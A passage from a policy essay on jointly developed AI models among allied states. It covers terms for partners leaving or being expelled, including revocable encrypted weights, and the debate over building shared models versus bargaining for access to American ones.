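Linnemann cites concerns among existing members too, with Rome and Tokyo worried that another partner would slow the programme and reduce their own companies' share of the work. Crosetto had been happy to invite Saudi Arabia, which has a lot of money and, he said, a need for technological growth. A rich country without a large aircraft industry presumably looks easier to admit than one with Airbus.

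States sharing an AI model should find part of this easier, because A keeps its own copy of the weights when B receives one, whereas giving Germany more of the engineering leaves less for Italy. Know-how and jobs could still cause disputes. If A's operating company contributes its own base model or training methods, it is in much the same position as Dassault and may prefer a smaller project that it runs alone.

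### Leaving, and being made to leave

If B withdraws after receiving a readable copy of the weights, the others can't reliably get that copy back, so the agreement should assume that B will keep it and should set the other consequences of leaving. B could lose its right to updates, new models and support. Its promises to guard the weights and not to publish or sell them should continue after it leaves, and a court or arbitrator should still have the power to hear a claim against it.

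A partner that can keep its copy of the model may be tempted to leave early. B could join for one good model, take the file and avoid paying for the next cluster. The simplest protection is to deliver each version only after B has paid for it. ITER instead requires a departing member to pay its remaining share of construction, which works if the others can collect the money.

Hosted access has the opposite problem, because a departing member loses everything it paid for. Britain contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. When it left the EU, it lost its role in the secure signal reserved for governments, under rules it had helped write. Britain considered asking for its money back, then set aside £92 million to study a system of its own, and dropped that plan in 2020. It had left the EU for reasons that had very little to do with satellites, and a state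 that joins an AI project may likewise lose access to the model because of an unrelated dispute.

Requiring A to refund B after a cut-off would make hosted access worth more to B. In the example, a refund of 10 would raise its value to 24 + 0.6 × 10 = 30, which equals its price. A bank or an international body outside A could hold the money from the start, so that B would not have to depend on A to send it after a serious dispute. The refund could fall each year as B gets more use from the model.

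Unlike an ordinary copy of the weights, an encrypted copy can be revoked when a partner leaves. If B leaves, A, C and D can issue themselves new key shares and destroy their old ones, so that B can no longer decrypt its file. This fails if B has already seen the decrypted weights or if any two of the others secretly kept their old shares. Decryption originally required three of the four shares, so the remaining partners would also want to lower the threshold to two of three. Otherwise, any one of them could block the other two.

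That power would worry B before it joined. Three partners could expel B to lock its file, and that risk would make a locked copy worth less to B. Expulsion should therefore require an independent body to find that B has broken a serious rule, such as the ban on passing on the weights. If the others exclude a partner for any other reason, that partner could receive a final readable version or its money back. Given the choice, it would probably take the readable version, and the others would have to consider that before they voted.

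### Bargain for access, or build together?

All of this assumes that allied states should build a model, but some advisers think most of them would do better to bargain for access to American ones. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, argues that the right strategy depends on how fast AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, some countries may do best to hold a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. The article describes such leverage as useful in almost every future, and joint development as one of several options.

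Bargaining is certainly cheaper than building frontier models. In an interview that Reed introduces, Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own. The European laboratory EFAI is starting with a little over €1 billion. Leicht thinks the $500 billion is worth spending. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that allies should combine their positions in the supply chain and use them to negotiate before committing to anything on that scale. Chatham House describes another option, in which a state commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs.

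The economist Cristina Caffarra considers this kind of bargain a trap. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) attacks another proposal by Leicht, in which American laboratories would supply the models and Europe would supply factories and industrial data. Supporters say both sides would keep their promises because they would need each other. In a second essay, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), Caffarra replies that bargaining power depends on outside options, and that a European manufacturer has none once it has built its production around one American model. She argues that no contract will protect the manufacturer as circumstances change, and she wants Europe to build its own technology.

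Her argument, which is close to Grossman, Hart and Moore's, identifies the main weakness of bargaining for access. A country that makes essential chip equipment has leverage only while the United States needs the equipment. If advanced AI helps American firms replace it, the leverage disappears at about the time access becomes most valuable. A Forethought newsletter discusses an extreme remedy, in which allies could destroy American data centres if the United States broke a deal to trade chips for access. No American government seems likely to agree to that, and using such a power could start a war.

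States and companies keep many long-term contracts, usually because breaking them would be expensive, so Caffarra goes too far in saying that such contracts are almost never enforceable. Her reasoning also applies to joint projects. If B pays for a cluster in A and gets only hosted access, it has replaced dependence on Washington with dependence on A. B may trust A more, and it has a vote, but it still has no outside option.

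The frontier premium matters for joint projects too. Suppose B could download a free model worth 20 to it. Joining the project with a readable copy gives B an expected gain of 18, so it would do better to keep its 30 and use the free model. Changing the control terms in the table above would not alter that. Caffarra points out that open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, have narrowed the gap with the American frontier. While the gap stays narrow, a joint project will have trouble raising money for a general-purpose model, however fair its terms are. Raising money would be easier for a model that nobody gives away, such as one suited to confidential government work.

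Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that such countries can preserve real choice by acting together. Its author, Douglas Rediker, recommends "modular sovereignty", according to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026). A country would keep some control and some alternatives in the most important layers, such as computing power, data and models, and manage its dependence on others in the rest. He thinks dependence turns into subordination when a country has no alternative left. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* proposes more specifically that countries share the cost of training and then run the model independently.

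Helping to build a joint model can also strengthen a partner's bargaining position with outside suppliers. Suppose access to an American model is worth 60 to partner B. If B has no alternative, the supplier can charge up to 60. If B holds a copy of a joint model worth 40 and has the chips to run it, the supplier can charge at most 20. B benefits from this lower limit even if it uses the American model every day and hardly touches the joint one.
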